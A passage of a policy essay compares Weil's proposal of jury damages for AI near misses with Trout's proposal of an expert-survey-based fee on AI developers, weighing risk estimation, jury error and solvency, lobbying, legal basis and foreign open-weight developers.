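Weil doubts that a fee would work as well for AI as a carbon tax does for the climate. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage and is easy to measure, but two models of the same size can carry very different risks. He prefers to wait until a system has failed before charging, because the failure gives some evidence of how dangerous the system was. Trout would reply that a government can't wait if the first failure may be catastrophic.

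Both plans require an estimate of the risk. Weil would have outside evaluators assess whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely that is. He points out that regulators also have to judge how large a risk is before deciding which precautions are worth requiring, and that they have less information than a jury has after a near miss.

He also argues that juries need not be accurate as long as their errors cancel out, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average. This is true only if developers can pay the larger awards. Suppose the right award is $900 billion, but half of juries award nothing and the other half award $1.8 trillion. The average is right, yet a developer with $1 trillion expects to pay only $500 billion. With a hundred near misses per catastrophe, the awards would be zero or $180 billion, which the developer could pay, and the errors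 would cancel out as Weil says.

Lobbying is a greater danger for a fee. An agency that revises its estimates every year gives developers a yearly chance to argue for lower ones. Farquhar and colleagues note that an insurer loses money if it sets its price too low, whereas a public assessor does not. Under Trout's survey, officials would not estimate the probability themselves, but they would still choose the questions and the experts and put a figure on the harm. If lobbyists persuaded them to value a $10 trillion pandemic at $5 trillion, the developer's fee would fall by more than half. Weil's plan would give developers fewer such chances once a legislature had passed it, but they would have as much reason to oppose its passage.

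The fee has a clearer legal basis than near-miss damages because Congress can tax dangerous activities without showing that anyone has been harmed. Developers might object that Congress cannot let a survey decide how much they owe. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a comparable challenge to a charge on telephone companies, where a federal agency sets the rate using a private company's projections. A survey of experts that included the developers' competitors would give private parties more power over the amount, so Congress would be wise to set a maximum fee and have an agency approve the survey's result.

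A foreign developer of open-weight models could escape both plans, just as it could escape a bond requirement. The fee has a further disadvantage with such developers because the government must know about a training run before it can charge for it, whereas near-miss damages begin with an incident that somebody has noticed.
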